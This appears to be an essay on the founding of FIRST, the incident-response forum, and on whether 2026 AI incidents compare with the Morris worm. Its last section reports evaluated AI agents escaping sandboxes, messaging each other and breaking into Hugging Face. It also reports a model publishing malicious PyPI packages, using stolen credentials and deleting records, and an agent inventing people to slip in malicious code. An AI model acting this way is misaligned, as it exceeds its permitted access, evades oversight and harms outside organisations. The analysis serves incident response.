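Members elected a ten-person steering committee, filling five seats each year. A candidate needed the signatures of six member teams, more than half of the founders. Six committee members made a quorum, and two-thirds of a quorum could decide most matters, so four people were sometimes enough. Few of the committee's decisions could hurt a member. It set general policy and could specify what communications equipment each team needed, but it had no right to tell a team how to handle an incident.

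Participants paid their own costs, and there was no membership fee. The steering committee and the secretariat could accept outside support. The system was easier to start because nobody had to negotiate how much each agency or country should contribute. The arrangement also favored teams whose sponsors could afford staff time and travel to meetings.

**Confidential information.** Recipients had to respect any limits the supplying team set on sharing its information, and "only the originator may relax any dissemination constraints." If the sender gave no instructions, the recipient could not pass the information on at all, which protected senders who forgot to set limits.

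This rule gave teams a reason to share reports with other members, because the sender kept control of a report and could promise a victim that the details would go no further without permission. But the sender might also restrict information that others badly needed, as CIAC had done during the WANK outbreak. The 1992 rule would have let CIAC do so again.

A related rule gave members no claim to information that another member had received under a non-disclosure agreement, for example from a manufacturer. Companies could therefore deal with one team without worrying that its membership in FIRST would give twenty others access to their secrets.

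Each member team was "responsible to its constituents first" and could use the press to reach them if necessary. Members were supposed to send notices to the rest of FIRST before publishing them, but only "where possible and appropriate". No team could speak for another, or for FIRST as a whole without the steering committee's authorization.

Putting constituents first made membership acceptable to sponsors, who were paying to protect their own users. Wack writes that otherwise a well-known team might attract calls from another agency's users, find it hard to turn them away, and become overwhelmed. The other agency might also resent its users going elsewhere.

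According to FIRST, the association was "not an official organization or legal entity". Participants acted as employees of the organizations that ran their teams. FIRST could not sign a contract or own a computer, but the agencies did not have to create a new body, which might have required approvals.

Having no legal existence may also have simplified questions of liability, though the Framework does not give this as a reason. Wack summarizes a 1989 legal paper by Geoffrey Stewart and David Sylvester, who warned that a response center could be liable for careless work, such as failing to protect the Internet after undertaking to do so, or reporting a nonexistent flaw in a company's product. If responders worked only as employees of their own organizations, each organization could apply its own legal advice and procedures, but a victim could still sue it.

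The members could amend these rules or dissolve FIRST by a two-thirds vote of all their representatives. Most of the rules lasted. A version on FIRST's website in 2009 had added membership fees, a second sponsor for new teams and a visit to their premises, but the provisions on voting, members' costs and the originator's control were unchanged. It also still included the statement that FIRST was not a legal entity, although the association had incorporated 14 years earlier.

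The Framework had no procedure for checking another team's analysis or correcting mistakes in it, although both had been problems with WANK. Advance notice let other members spot errors before publication, but they did not have to look for them, and the team that wrote the notice did not have to wait for their comments.

### How a report could travel

An imaginary case from 1993 shows how the rules worked together. A laboratory tells CIAC about a flaw in a program from Sun Microsystems that lets any user take full control of the machine. CIAC wants CERT/CC, which has more experience with UNIX, to test it.

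CIAC does not have to share the report. If it does, it can remove the laboratory's name and mark the message for CERT/CC's staff only. It should also protect the message in transit, because the Framework requires security suited to the sensitivity of the information. CERT/CC may then test the flaw, but it has to call CIAC for permission before telling Sun, even though Sun has a team in FIRST. It would also need permission to forward an unmarked message. A more experienced sender would have given CERT/CC permission in the original message to share the details with Sun.

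CIAC agrees, and Sun's engineers start working on a patch and send CERT/CC a draft under a non-disclosure agreement. CIAC has no right to see the draft, even though its report led to the patch. If CERT/CC thinks CIAC could help test the patch, it needs Sun's consent to share the draft.

Meanwhile, the Navy's team catches an intruder using the same flaw. The Navy discovered this on its own machines, so it is the originator of that information and can warn its users immediately without permission from CIAC or Sun. It may not know that either is involved. The other teams would benefit from hearing about the intruder, and FIRST exists to help them do so, but the Navy may keep the information to itself.

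CERT/CC faces a harder choice if a university reports a similar attack. Its own constituents are then in danger, and it is responsible to them first "in all situations". But it learned how the flaw works from CIAC, which has forbidden publication, and the rule on the originator's control has no exception for emergencies. The Framework does not state which rule takes priority. The sentence about constituents appears under the heading of public release, so it probably meant a team could publish its own findings without waiting for the others, not that it could publish someone else's. CERT/CC's safest course would be to ask CIAC to lift the restriction. If nobody answered, it could still warn managers using only what it had learned from the university, such as by advising them to turn the program off.

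Once Sun has a patch, CERT/CC drafts an advisory. If there is time, it sends the text to the other members before publishing it, so CIAC and the Navy can prepare notices for their own users. CERT/CC publishes the advisory under its own name because it needs the steering committee's agreement to present it as FIRST's advice.

Suppose instead that CERT/CC had ignored CIAC's marking and published the flaw in the first week. CIAC could have sought CERT/CC's expulsion, but it would have been quicker to stop sending it reports. Teams depended on one another for information they could not get elsewhere, so a team known for leaking could lose much of what it had joined to get.

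### NIST as secretariat

The secretariat, run by NIST, arranged meetings, kept profiles of the members, distributed documents and advised organizations that wanted to set up a team or join. It did not answer emergency calls or analyze attacks. Steinauer, who oversaw NIST's participation, also chaired the steering committee in 1993. The Framework limited a chair to two consecutive one-year terms but set no limit on how long an organization could serve as secretariat.

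NIST also ran FIRST's public archive. FIRST (1993) describes the archive as a computer on the Internet that held the association's rules, membership forms and information about each team. Anyone could use it to find a response team. People could fetch files over the network, request them by email, or dial into NIST's electronic bulletin board.

The archive's Internet name was first.org, but its IP address was the same as the one Wack had given in 1991 for NIST's own computer security archive. FIRST, which had no legal existence and could not own a computer, was apparently using one of NIST's.

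CERT/CC also sponsored and hosted the first five annual conferences, up to 1993, according to the Software Engineering Institute. Members were supposed to pay their own way, but a new team had to cover only its own staff and travel, because two organizations with federal funding were paying for much of what the members shared. Without those two organizations, FIRST might have needed fees from the beginning.

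### The members in March 1993

NIST's announcement of 19 March 1993 listed 21 teams and five liaisons. The Army's team and NASA's SPAN team were no longer on the list, and NIST did not explain why. Twelve teams had joined since 1990.

| Group | Initial members | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 9 | 8 |
| CERT/CC and US universities | 1 | 2 |
| US companies | 0 | 6 |
| Europe | 1 | 5 |
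| Total | 11 | 21 |

US government teams had gone from a large majority to a little over a third of the membership. The university that joined was Purdue, where Spafford worked. The companies were Digital Equipment, Sun, Unisys, Motorola, the telephone company Sprint and the defense contractor TRW.

The manufacturers had been absent from the meeting after the Morris worm. Once they joined, responders could meet staff from Digital and Sun in the same association as the other teams. However, the two companies were competitors, and neither would have wanted the other to read about its unrepaired flaws. Because the originator of information controlled who could see it, a team could send the details of a flaw to Sun alone.

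The European members came from Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. The German team was a virus center at the University of Karlsruhe, and the British one belonged to a government computing agency. The Dutch team served the research network SURFnet and had two members of the network's staff, with help from university specialists.

The Danish team had formed because of an incident recounted by Slayton and Clarke, in which two hackers in Denmark tried to enter NASA computers. NASA alerted CERT/CC and the computing center that ran the Danish research network, and the center worked with CERT/CC and the Danish police to identify and catch the hackers. In the summer of 1991 the network set up its own team, which appears on NIST's list as NORDUnet. CERT/CC had an interest in helping such teams because intruders abroad were attacking American networks.

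NIST described the forum as a partnership between North America and Europe, but all of its North American members were in the United States, and it had no members from other continents. IBM and AT&T had shown early interest by sending people to the first workshop in 1989, but neither was on the 1993 list, even as a liaison.

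## What made the founding possible

The obvious explanations for the founding are a shock, a small number of actors and their shared technical culture. In its own short history, FIRST emphasizes shocks, with the Morris worm leading to CERT/CC and the WANK worm leading to FIRST. But computer networks had at least two other serious emergencies in the years before November 1988, and neither produced a lasting institution.

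### Emergencies that founded nothing

In August 1986, a computer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California reported an accounting error because someone had created an account without a billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) recounts how Stoll and his colleagues decided to watch the intruder instead of locking him out. They connected printers to the incoming lines, recorded his keystrokes and traced his calls. Over ten months he tried to enter about 450 computers, mostly at military sites and defense contractors, and got into more than 30. The trail led to a city in West Germany. The laboratory planted fake files about missile defense research to keep him connected long enough for technicians to finish the trace, and he spent more than an hour reading them.

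Stoll suspected espionage, so these break-ins were in one way more alarming than the Morris worm. But hardly anyone knew about them while they were happening. The intruder read other people's email, so the laboratory discussed him by telephone and told only the threatened sites and a few others it trusted. His victims' machines kept working, and most of their managers noticed nothing. Only five sites contacted the laboratory after detecting an attempt. The police took little interest until someone could put a figure on the loss. According to Stoll, "no one agency had clear responsibility", and officials commonly replied that the problem was interesting but not theirs to handle.

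In an article published in May 1988, Stoll concluded that the networks needed a "central clearinghouse" to receive reports of security problems, judge their importance and distribute solutions that people could trust. Six months later, the Morris worm gave a sponsor a reason to act on the idea. Participants in the post-mortem meeting on the worm asked for much the same thing, and DARPA began paying for it within weeks.

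The Christmas Tree program of December 1987 spread openly and quickly. Ferbrache wrote in *DECnet*, an April 1990 article for the newsletter Virus Bulletin, that a student at a West German university had created it to send greetings to his friends. It drew a tree on the screen and mailed itself to everyone in the user's address files. Each recipient had to run it, so it was not strictly a worm. It spread from the European academic network to an American one and then into VNet, IBM's private worldwide network, which it brought to a standstill. According to Time, IBM staff heard a warning over the public address system only when it was too late to save the mail system.

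This emergency stopped work as visibly as the Morris worm did, yet the organizations involved formed no joint body afterwards. The most likely reason is that IBM owned VNet, the worst-affected network, and could clean it up without having to persuade other owners to act.

IBM eventually set up response teams across the company. In *Organizing a Corporate Anti-Virus Effort*, Fedeli (1991), an IBM manager, credits the model to the workshops that NIST and the SEI held in 1989 and 1990 and does not mention the Christmas Tree program. He draws on two years' experience, so IBM probably started shortly before the first workshop, but still about a year after its own network failed. A few IBM researchers had been analyzing viruses on their own long before headquarters took an interest.

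The Father Christmas worm of December 1988 also spread widely but did little harm, and the managers of the DECnet networks responded only by naming security contacts and starting work on procedures.

The Morris worm differed from all of these. It interrupted work at many separately owned sites on the same day, everyone knew about it, and no site could solve the whole problem alone. Four cases are too few to prove that an emergency needs all these features to produce an institution, but they do show that a large shock is not always enough. Britain's experience also shows this. Ferbrache wrote in 1990, after worms on two networks and a destructive program distributed on diskettes, that the country still had no governmental body comparable to CERT/CC. He hoped that someone would see the need for one.

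### Whether FIRST needed the WANK worm

Pethia gave the Senate a different history of FIRST in 1996. He said that DARPA had recognized "from the beginning" that one organization could not serve every community of users, so it based its model on several. In his account, DARPA then worked with NIST to create a way for the teams to interact, which became FIRST. He did not mention WANK in this history of the association.

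Documents from before the WANK worm support most of this. In December 1988, DARPA called the CERT Coordination Center a prototype for other teams. The organizers of the first workshop were already working on a cooperative network of centers before WANK appeared, so they cannot have gotten the idea from it.

The WANK worm could still have persuaded the teams to turn a loose plan into an association with members and rules. No document from before October 1989 describes such an association. The timing only weakly supports this explanation, however. DARPA announced CERT/CC five weeks after the Morris worm, while the CERT-System came thirteen months after WANK, following a June 1990 workshop that could well have taken place without the worm.

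The association's rules do not look much like a reaction to WANK either, since they included no procedure for checking analyses or correcting errors. They did control who could see shared information, but the teams would have needed such rules to exchange any sensitive report.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Pethia's center depended on DARPA's money, and he was describing its foresight eight years later. FIRST had an equally good reason to present itself as the answer to a proven need. Judging by the documents, the Morris worm led to both the first team and the plan for others, and some kind of network would probably have followed without WANK. WANK may have made the teams more willing to commit, and perhaps led them to agree sooner.

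### What the eleven founders shared

The founders were few partly because response teams were new. An association formed in 1990 had to bring together about a dozen organizations, most less than two years old and with few habits to give up. These conditions were partly the founders' own work, because DARPA and NIST had encouraged agencies to copy a common model and had chosen whom to invite to the first workshop.

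Public money made it easier for these teams to be frank. Fedeli writes that most companies, especially banks and computer companies, were reluctant to share figures on virus incidents because they feared for their reputation and their customers' confidence. Pethia told the Senate much the same five years later. A break-in could embarrass an Energy Department laboratory, but the laboratory would not lose customers to NASA. The teams also did not compete for users, since each sponsor had already decided whom its team would serve.

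The teams also had overlapping problems. NASA's Goddard center, the SPAN team and SPAN-France all dealt with the same network, and Energy Department physicists used DECnet computers that could reach it. An intruder who got into one agency's machines could use them to attack another's, so each team had a practical interest in how well the others did their work.

There is less evidence for a shared technical culture. The researchers who stopped the Morris worm had one, since they knew UNIX well and many knew one another. But Slayton and Clarke note that response teams were largely distinct from the people who had developed the Internet, and some of CERT/CC's first staff had never worked in computer security. The founders looked after different machines, some running UNIX and others VMS, for users ranging from university scientists to the armed services. They also differed in how openly they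 shared information, as CERT/CC published advisories for anyone to read, while CIAC restricted some of its bulletins to the Energy Department.

The founders needed a rule that only the originator of confidential information could release it, which suggests that they did not all have the same instincts about handling it. Their jobs were similar, however, since staff at every team took reports, looked for a remedy and warned their users. In a 1998 handbook for new teams, CERT/CC rated the willingness to follow procedures and to deal professionally with people as far more important than technical experience. This mattered for the association's later growth, because newcomers could learn procedures without having belonged to the old boy network.

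### A sponsor, a convener and remedies that traveled

The Morris worm prompted proposals for two centers in November 1988. The national center planned for NIST and the NSA had more official support, but only DARPA's center opened, because DARPA alone could pay for it and had an institute ready to run it. Stoll's laboratory had no such sponsor and no money for an investigation that lasted nearly a year, and its staff were constantly tempted to give up.

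The teams also needed someone to bring them together. CERT/CC and NIST could invite the Air Force, NASA and the Energy Department to a workshop without seeming to claim authority over them, because neither could give them orders. The civilian agencies and the French might have been warier if one of the armed services had tried to organize the association. This is a guess, but later events in Europe show that the convener's role could become sensitive.

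Finally, the teams had fixes worth sharing. Thousands of sites used the same few operating systems, so a patch from Berkeley worked on many machines elsewhere. Quick defenses such as the decoy against WANK worked equally well across sites, and Ferbrache thought that similar tricks would hold off most worms while experts analyzed them. If every site had needed its own solution, reports from other teams would have had little practical use.

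Fixes that sites could share were not enough to create an institution. The intruder whom Stoll tracked tried to exploit several flaws that the Berkeley laboratory had repaired long before but that remained open at many other installations. The repairs existed in 1986, but no organization was responsible for passing them on.

### A team without government money

Australia is a test of how much these conditions mattered once CERT/CC existed. AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995) describes how attacks over the country's academic network increased sharply in 1992. One group of intruders used three universities in Brisbane to attack institutions abroad. According to Slayton and Clarke, NASA subsidized Australia's connection to the rest of the Internet, so the universities risked losing substantial research funding if they could not stop the attacks.

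The three universities already worked well together and had jointly caught the intruders. They then asked the federal government to pay for a permanent response team. It refused in late 1992, so the universities decided to pay for the team themselves. Their staff prepared premises and some crude software for tracking incidents in February 1993, and the Security Emergency Response Team opened on 8 March. After signing a contract with the academic network, it became AUSCERT on 1 April 1994.

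The Australian founders had faced a shock and a threat to their money, and only three organizations had to agree. They were able to go ahead despite the government's refusal because three universities could afford a small team. AusCERT estimated that a team on call day and night needed at least three full-time staff, and that one technician could manage one new incident a day with 20 others still open. The universities could hardly have built the national center that the Pentagon had wanted.

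The Australians could also model their team on CERT/CC, which exchanged many messages with them and held a conference call about what a team needed. The two teams had to agree on details as small as how to write a date, since Americans and Australians would read 1/8/94 differently. CERT/CC's help probably made up for much of the Australians' lack of money and experience.

For its first year the team had no authority and, as it put it, "just existed". The team took a long time to persuade other universities that they needed it, and it considered itself accepted only when most of their computer center directors contributed funds. Sites were slow to register an emergency contact until the team had been unable to reach anyone in several incidents. A shock to three universities was enough to start the team, but the others joined in after they had seen it work or had trouble of their own.

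### Why EuroCERT closed

EuroCERT had several advantages that the Australians lacked. In 1995, representatives of seven European response teams formed a task force with support from TERENA, the association of Europe's research and education networks. They recommended a service that would keep contact details for teams, pass reports across borders and compile an overall picture of attacks. TERENA paid for a pilot from 1997, and the British academic network and its response team ran it. Damir Rajnovic, who had worked for Croatia's academic team and served on the task force, became its principal operator.

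Other response teams had helped design EuroCERT, but some considered it too "top-down" and thought it competed with their own work. Some teams wanted it to forward messages, while others expected it to handle incidents. In September 1999, with its funding about to run out, Rajnovic took a job at the network equipment maker Cisco and EuroCERT closed.

About a week later, several teams met in Amsterdam and decided against a permanent coordination center because their needs were too different. They agreed to keep meeting and to find a way to introduce new teams to established ones. This led to Trusted Introducer, which listed known teams and, for a fee, checked whether a team followed good practice. It opened in September 2000 and had accredited 48 teams by 2006. Two of the people who had recommended EuroCERT, Don Stikvoort and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, designed the service, and their companies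 ran it.

Europe's teams resisted a central body that might do their own jobs, but they did not object to paying one or letting it inspect them. The founders of the CERT-System had avoided such resistance by leaving every incident to the teams and giving the secretariat only administrative work. EuroCERT also did not follow a recent emergency, which may have made it harder for the teams to compromise on its role.

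A top-down approach worked in South Korea, which had no existing national team. The government created one in 1996, within a new agency and on the model of CERT/CC, and it joined FIRST two years later. EuroCERT, by contrast, had to find a place among teams that already had users and budgets and answered to national networks.

### Growth and the strain on trust

FIRST grew quickly after 1993, and its membership became less like the group that had founded it.

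| Date | Member teams | Outside the United States | Commercial teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| March 1993 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| September 1996 | 59 | 17 | 23 |

The association's membership became commercial faster than it became international. By September 1996, 42 of the 59 members were still American and another 13 were European. But 39 percent were commercial, making them the largest group, ahead of civilian government and of universities and research. These commercial members had obligations to customers, which most of the founders had not had.

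In July 1996, FIRST appointed an eleven-person task force to consider its future. According to Slayton and Clarke's summary of the April 1997 progress report, the task force called cooperation the most important outside support that any response team needed, because incidents almost always involved the users of several teams. It expected companies to find cooperation difficult, either because they competed or because they had promised their customers confidentiality. FIRST had begun as a small group whose members trusted one another, and the task force thought that keeping this trust in a more open organization would be "a major challenge".

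The worry about companies proved exaggerated. Slayton and Clarke found that it faded as early leaders of academic and government teams took commercial jobs. Stikvoort left the Dutch academic team in 1998 to start a consulting company, and Kossakowski left the German one at about the same time. They took their contacts with them, so a member's employer became a poor guide to whether others trusted him. The lack of commercial rivalry had probably made FIRST easier to found, but the organization could continue even with such rivalry.

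Members also replaced some personal trust with rules and software. In the 1990s they adopted Pretty Good Privacy, a program that encrypts messages and lets the recipient check who sent them. At a session of the 1996 conference, members vouched for one another's encryption keys, and by 1998 every applicant had to supply a key. Such checks could have helped the managers who could not tell in November 1988 whether a patch was genuine. In June 1998, an Internet standards group that included several FIRST members published guidelines on what a team should tell the public about its users, authority and policies.

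The Melissa virus tested these arrangements in March 1999. It spread around the world faster than any earlier virus, and people called CERT/CC from countries as far apart as Sweden, Qatar and New Zealand. The exchange of remedies worked reasonably well. Australia's team republished CERT/CC's advisory, Japan's published it in Japanese and Germany's sent it to its mailing list. But FIRST took almost four days to ask its members how the virus had affected them, collect the answers and produce a global summary, and Kossakowski later recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

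Many countries had no team to ask, and better cooperation among existing members could not have fixed that. The delay also shows that an advisory was much easier to share than a global summary of what was happening, because one team could write an advisory for everybody, but a summary required many busy teams to report promptly about their own users.

### Trust by region

At FIRST's 1999 conference, Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC presented a plan for a global response system. They wanted it to depend less on trust between individuals, but doubted that any single organization could win the trust of every nation. Slayton and Clarke argue that the result was a patchwork. Advisories, patches and encryption spread around the world, while training, accreditation and the closest working relationships developed mainly within regions.

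They attribute this to how the system grew rather than to anything inherently local about repairing computers. People formed friendships at meetings they could easily attend. FIRST's members held smaller technical meetings during the year, where they spoke more openly than at the public conference and went out to dinner afterwards, but most of those who came were from nearby. FIRST did not hold an annual conference in the Asia-Pacific region until 1999, and the next one there was in 2005. Teams from Japan and South Korea first joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010.

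Regional organizations also provided much of the money. The European Commission paid for a two-day training course for new teams. The organizers added a social evening because participants wanted time to get to know one another. Asia-Pacific teams formed their own association, APCERT, in 2003. Because the region's countries differed greatly in wealth, APCERT charged no membership fees and had its steering committee assess new members.

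An attempt to automate the exchange of incident reports had similar limits. European teams began developing a common data format in 2000, and it became an Internet standard in 2007. But the format allowed so many options that two teams had to agree in detail on how to fill it in before they could use it, so in practice it worked only for teams that already trusted each other. Different groups adopted different versions, and the European teams eventually lost interest.

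Response teams in the region could trust one another even when their governments were not friendly. Hackers in China and South Korea often attacked Japanese sites over historical grievances, such as a prime minister's visit to a shrine that honors convicted war criminals among the war dead. The three countries' response teams nevertheless held a joint exercise with Internet providers in 2004, a year before their officials agreed that the teams should cooperate. As with the American founders, overlapping problems seem to have mattered more than a common culture.

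Slayton and Clarke's history ends in the early 2000s and relies partly on interviews with 17 early leaders, who may remember personal friendships better than routine messages from strangers. FIRST has also grown far beyond what the doubters of the 1990s expected. SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports a record rise in membership in 2025, to more than 820 teams. Early in 2026, SecurityBrief Asia reported more than 837 teams, 204 liaisons and four associates in 115 countries. That is about 14 times the number of teams in 1996.

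This growth shows that the association could survive without most of the conditions present at its founding. It is weaker evidence that members worldwide trust one another, because a team can join and read shared notices but rarely send anything confidential. FIRST counted 700 people at its annual conference in Denver in June 2026, so over a hundred teams sent nobody, even if every team that attended sent only one person. Much of the contact between teams still takes place within regions. For October and November 2026, FIRST scheduled separate symposia for Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, and the Asia-Pacific region, the last two jointly with AfricaCERT and APCERT respectively.

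## Whether AI has had a comparable shock

Five properties of the Morris worm probably helped the emergency lead to a new institution. The worm struck many organizations on the same day. Victims saw it themselves because their machines slowed down or stopped. Morris belonged to the research community but acted alone, so no agency or company had to admit fault before asking for help. The damage was mild, since people lost working time but not their files. A remedy that worked at one site worked at most others.

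Kelty (2010) points out in *The Morris Worm* that the overload from repeated reinfection destroyed nothing but let people detect the worm immediately. With a better check against reinfection, the worm might have gone unnoticed for much longer, as Stoll's intruder did.

These properties come from one success and a few failures, so a different kind of shock might also produce an institution. But they are still useful for comparing the worm with the AI incidents of 2026, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. In the best-known cases, AI models that companies or governments were testing took harmful actions against outside organizations and people.

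### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI is a frontier developer, meaning it builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the summer of 2026, it was measuring how well its models could exploit security holes. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and acting on the results, and they were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that could not solve their tasks got around the isolation, passed messages to one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

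OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the managers who dealt with it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. It had also gone to law enforcement but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible. On 19 July,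 an alert about OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to investigate. It made the connection to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, and analyzed them with AI models of their own, much as MIT and Berkeley had taken the worm apart. But the commands in the logs alone did not identify the source, and only OpenAI had the records of the test. Hugging Face's public announcement allowed OpenAI to compare its own findings with what Hugging Face had reported. If Hugging Face had told only the police, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

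The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently related to the tests. The damage was therefore mild, and Hugging Face had seen it. However, Hugging Face was the only main victim, and the company responsible was one that any joint body for AI incidents would want as a member.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

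OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the three victims on 27 July and published the report on 30 July.

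In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had left the connection open. The search took a week, but the earliest break-ins dated from April, and at least one victim had gone about three months without a warning. Anthropic at first reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

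The search had also missed some records. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, used software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

One of Anthropic's cases reached several organizations at once. A model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the fifteen belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. PyPI handled the package much as it would any other malware, and nobody there seems to have known that it came from an AI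 test.

In July, Anthropic had called the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend. It withdrew this view in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The July report had mentioned access to several hundred rows of one company's data. The September assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

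In 1988, anyone who caught a copy of the worm could check what others wrote about it. The organizations affected in Anthropic's case could not do this, because Anthropic held the records. Anthropic published one transcript but withheld others to protect them. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks.

### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had the shortest delay. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI informed GitHub, where most of the activity had taken place, and published its findings on 4 August.

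AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used program and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and another member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Both saw the attack, but they probably didn't know it came from a government test until AISI and GitHub notified the people involved.

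AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic, although AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test. It found no resulting harm in the outside world, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

### The five properties compared

| Property | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases | AISI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
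| Many organizations at once | One main victim | A few victims over several months; 15 systems installed one package | One software project and some individuals |
| Victims saw it themselves | Yes, but not who was responsible | Two of the first three victims had not; Anthropic could not at first reach the other | Partly |
| An outsider caused it | No, a frontier developer | No, a frontier developer and its test partner | No, a government body |
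| Mild damage | Yes | Mostly, but one model deleted records | Yes |
| A shared remedy | Repairs for the security holes | Stronger passwords and sealed test networks | Careful review of code |

None of the cases has all five properties. The largest difference from 1988 is who was responsible. Universities could discuss the worm freely because none of them had released it, while a developer that reports an AI incident is often describing its own mistake. This could make developers more cautious about what they share. But the organizations with the most useful records also know about the problem from direct experience, unlike the software vendors in 1988.

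The remedies are also harder to share. Anthropic's models mostly got in through simple security holes, such as weak passwords, which victims can repair. But no patch exists for a model's willingness to exploit them. When Anthropic edited the record of Claude Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its own case, AISI could not be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

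Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in Anthropic's simulations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, and two later models did so in about a third. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the tests try to provoke bad behavior. It thinks changes in training account for some of the improvement, but other developers cannot install those changes the way sites could install Berkeley's patches. Similarly, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures that the company took in its own systems and required of its partners.

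### Attacks by people using AI agents

People can also use AI agents to attack computers on purpose. Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reports warnings from Rob Joyce and Dave Luber, two former cybersecurity directors of the NSA, who spoke at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Joyce said that agents could look for security holes around the clock, while defenders still relied on people to review alerts and approve updates. The techniques were not necessarily new, but AI was getting much better at finding problems that organizations had neglected for years. Luber thought that ransomware gangs could acquire more flaws that vendors did not yet know about. Five years earlier, the hackers who used such flaws had mainly worked for governments.

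Such attacks could resemble the Morris worm more closely in some respects than the summer's test cases do. They can hit many organizations, outsiders carry them out, and the same precautions can protect many victims. But they are likely to come from many attackers with different aims, and the damage may not be mild.

Attacks carried out by AI agents fall within the work of existing response teams. A team can remove an intruder, fix a vulnerability and warn its constituency whether a person or an AI agent entered the commands. Anyone who thinks of AI incidents mainly as attacks of this kind could reasonably conclude that FIRST's members need better tools and that a new community would duplicate their work.

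The argument is less convincing for the test cases. Hugging Face's responders reconstructed thousands of commands but could not tell whose agent had sent them, and the victims in Anthropic's case did not know there was an incident to report. A response team could help such victims once someone told them about the incident. But investigators needed the developer's records and people who understood how the model had been trained to find out why it had left its test or whether it had attacked anyone else.

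### Whether this was AI's "Morris worm moment"

People had begun to compare AI incidents with the Morris worm before the Hugging Face case. In June 2026, researchers presented a prototype worm that used an AI model to choose its methods, and the software security specialist Gary McGraw told Fortune (2026) that it should be a wake-up call like the worm of 1988. He said each earlier worm had relied on a particular flaw, while this one could try any flaw it found. If he is right, no single patch would stop such a worm, as the title of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, suggests. Page also reported that not all experts saw cause for panic. The prototype was an experiment, so unlike the Morris worm it left no group of victims with a common problem.

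The best-known comparison came from Joyce, who told the Black Hat audience that he had to go back to the Morris worm to find an equivalent to the Hugging Face intrusion. Nextgov quotes him as calling the intrusion a "watershed moment". He was talking about its effect on how people think about their infrastructure, so the small number of victims does not refute him. He advised installing manufacturers' patches on internet-facing devices immediately, without the usual testing, because attackers could now exploit a newly announced flaw before the tests were finished.

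Bruce Schneier, a security writer, made the comparison to raise a different question, about legal responsibility. He wrote on Schneier on Security that both cases were experiments that had escaped, and asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the law they used against Morris. The answer would not settle whether the incident could lead to a new institution.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) develops the institutional comparison furthest. It argues that an accident that does little damage and has an understandable cause is useful because it gives people time to prepare for deliberate attacks. It also warns that CERT/CC's founders announced the center quickly but took years to build a network of trust around it. OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, so the essay is wrong that the truth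 emerged weeks later in a conference talk, but it is right that Hugging Face learned who was responsible from OpenAI itself.

Others preferred the phrase "warning shot", including OpenAI itself and *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington research organization CNAS. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the incident a turning point that AI developers had long expected and did not know how to prevent. These claims are about danger, and they could all be correct even if the incident never leads anyone to found a new organization.

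Several security specialists thought the reaction was excessive. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar called the Hugging Face case a failure of containment and argued that long-established security basics still decided the outcome. The SANS Institute made the same point in the title of a practitioner panel, *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. They may well be right about the technical lessons, but DARPA founded the CERT Coordination Center even though better basic security would also have stopped much of the Morris worm.

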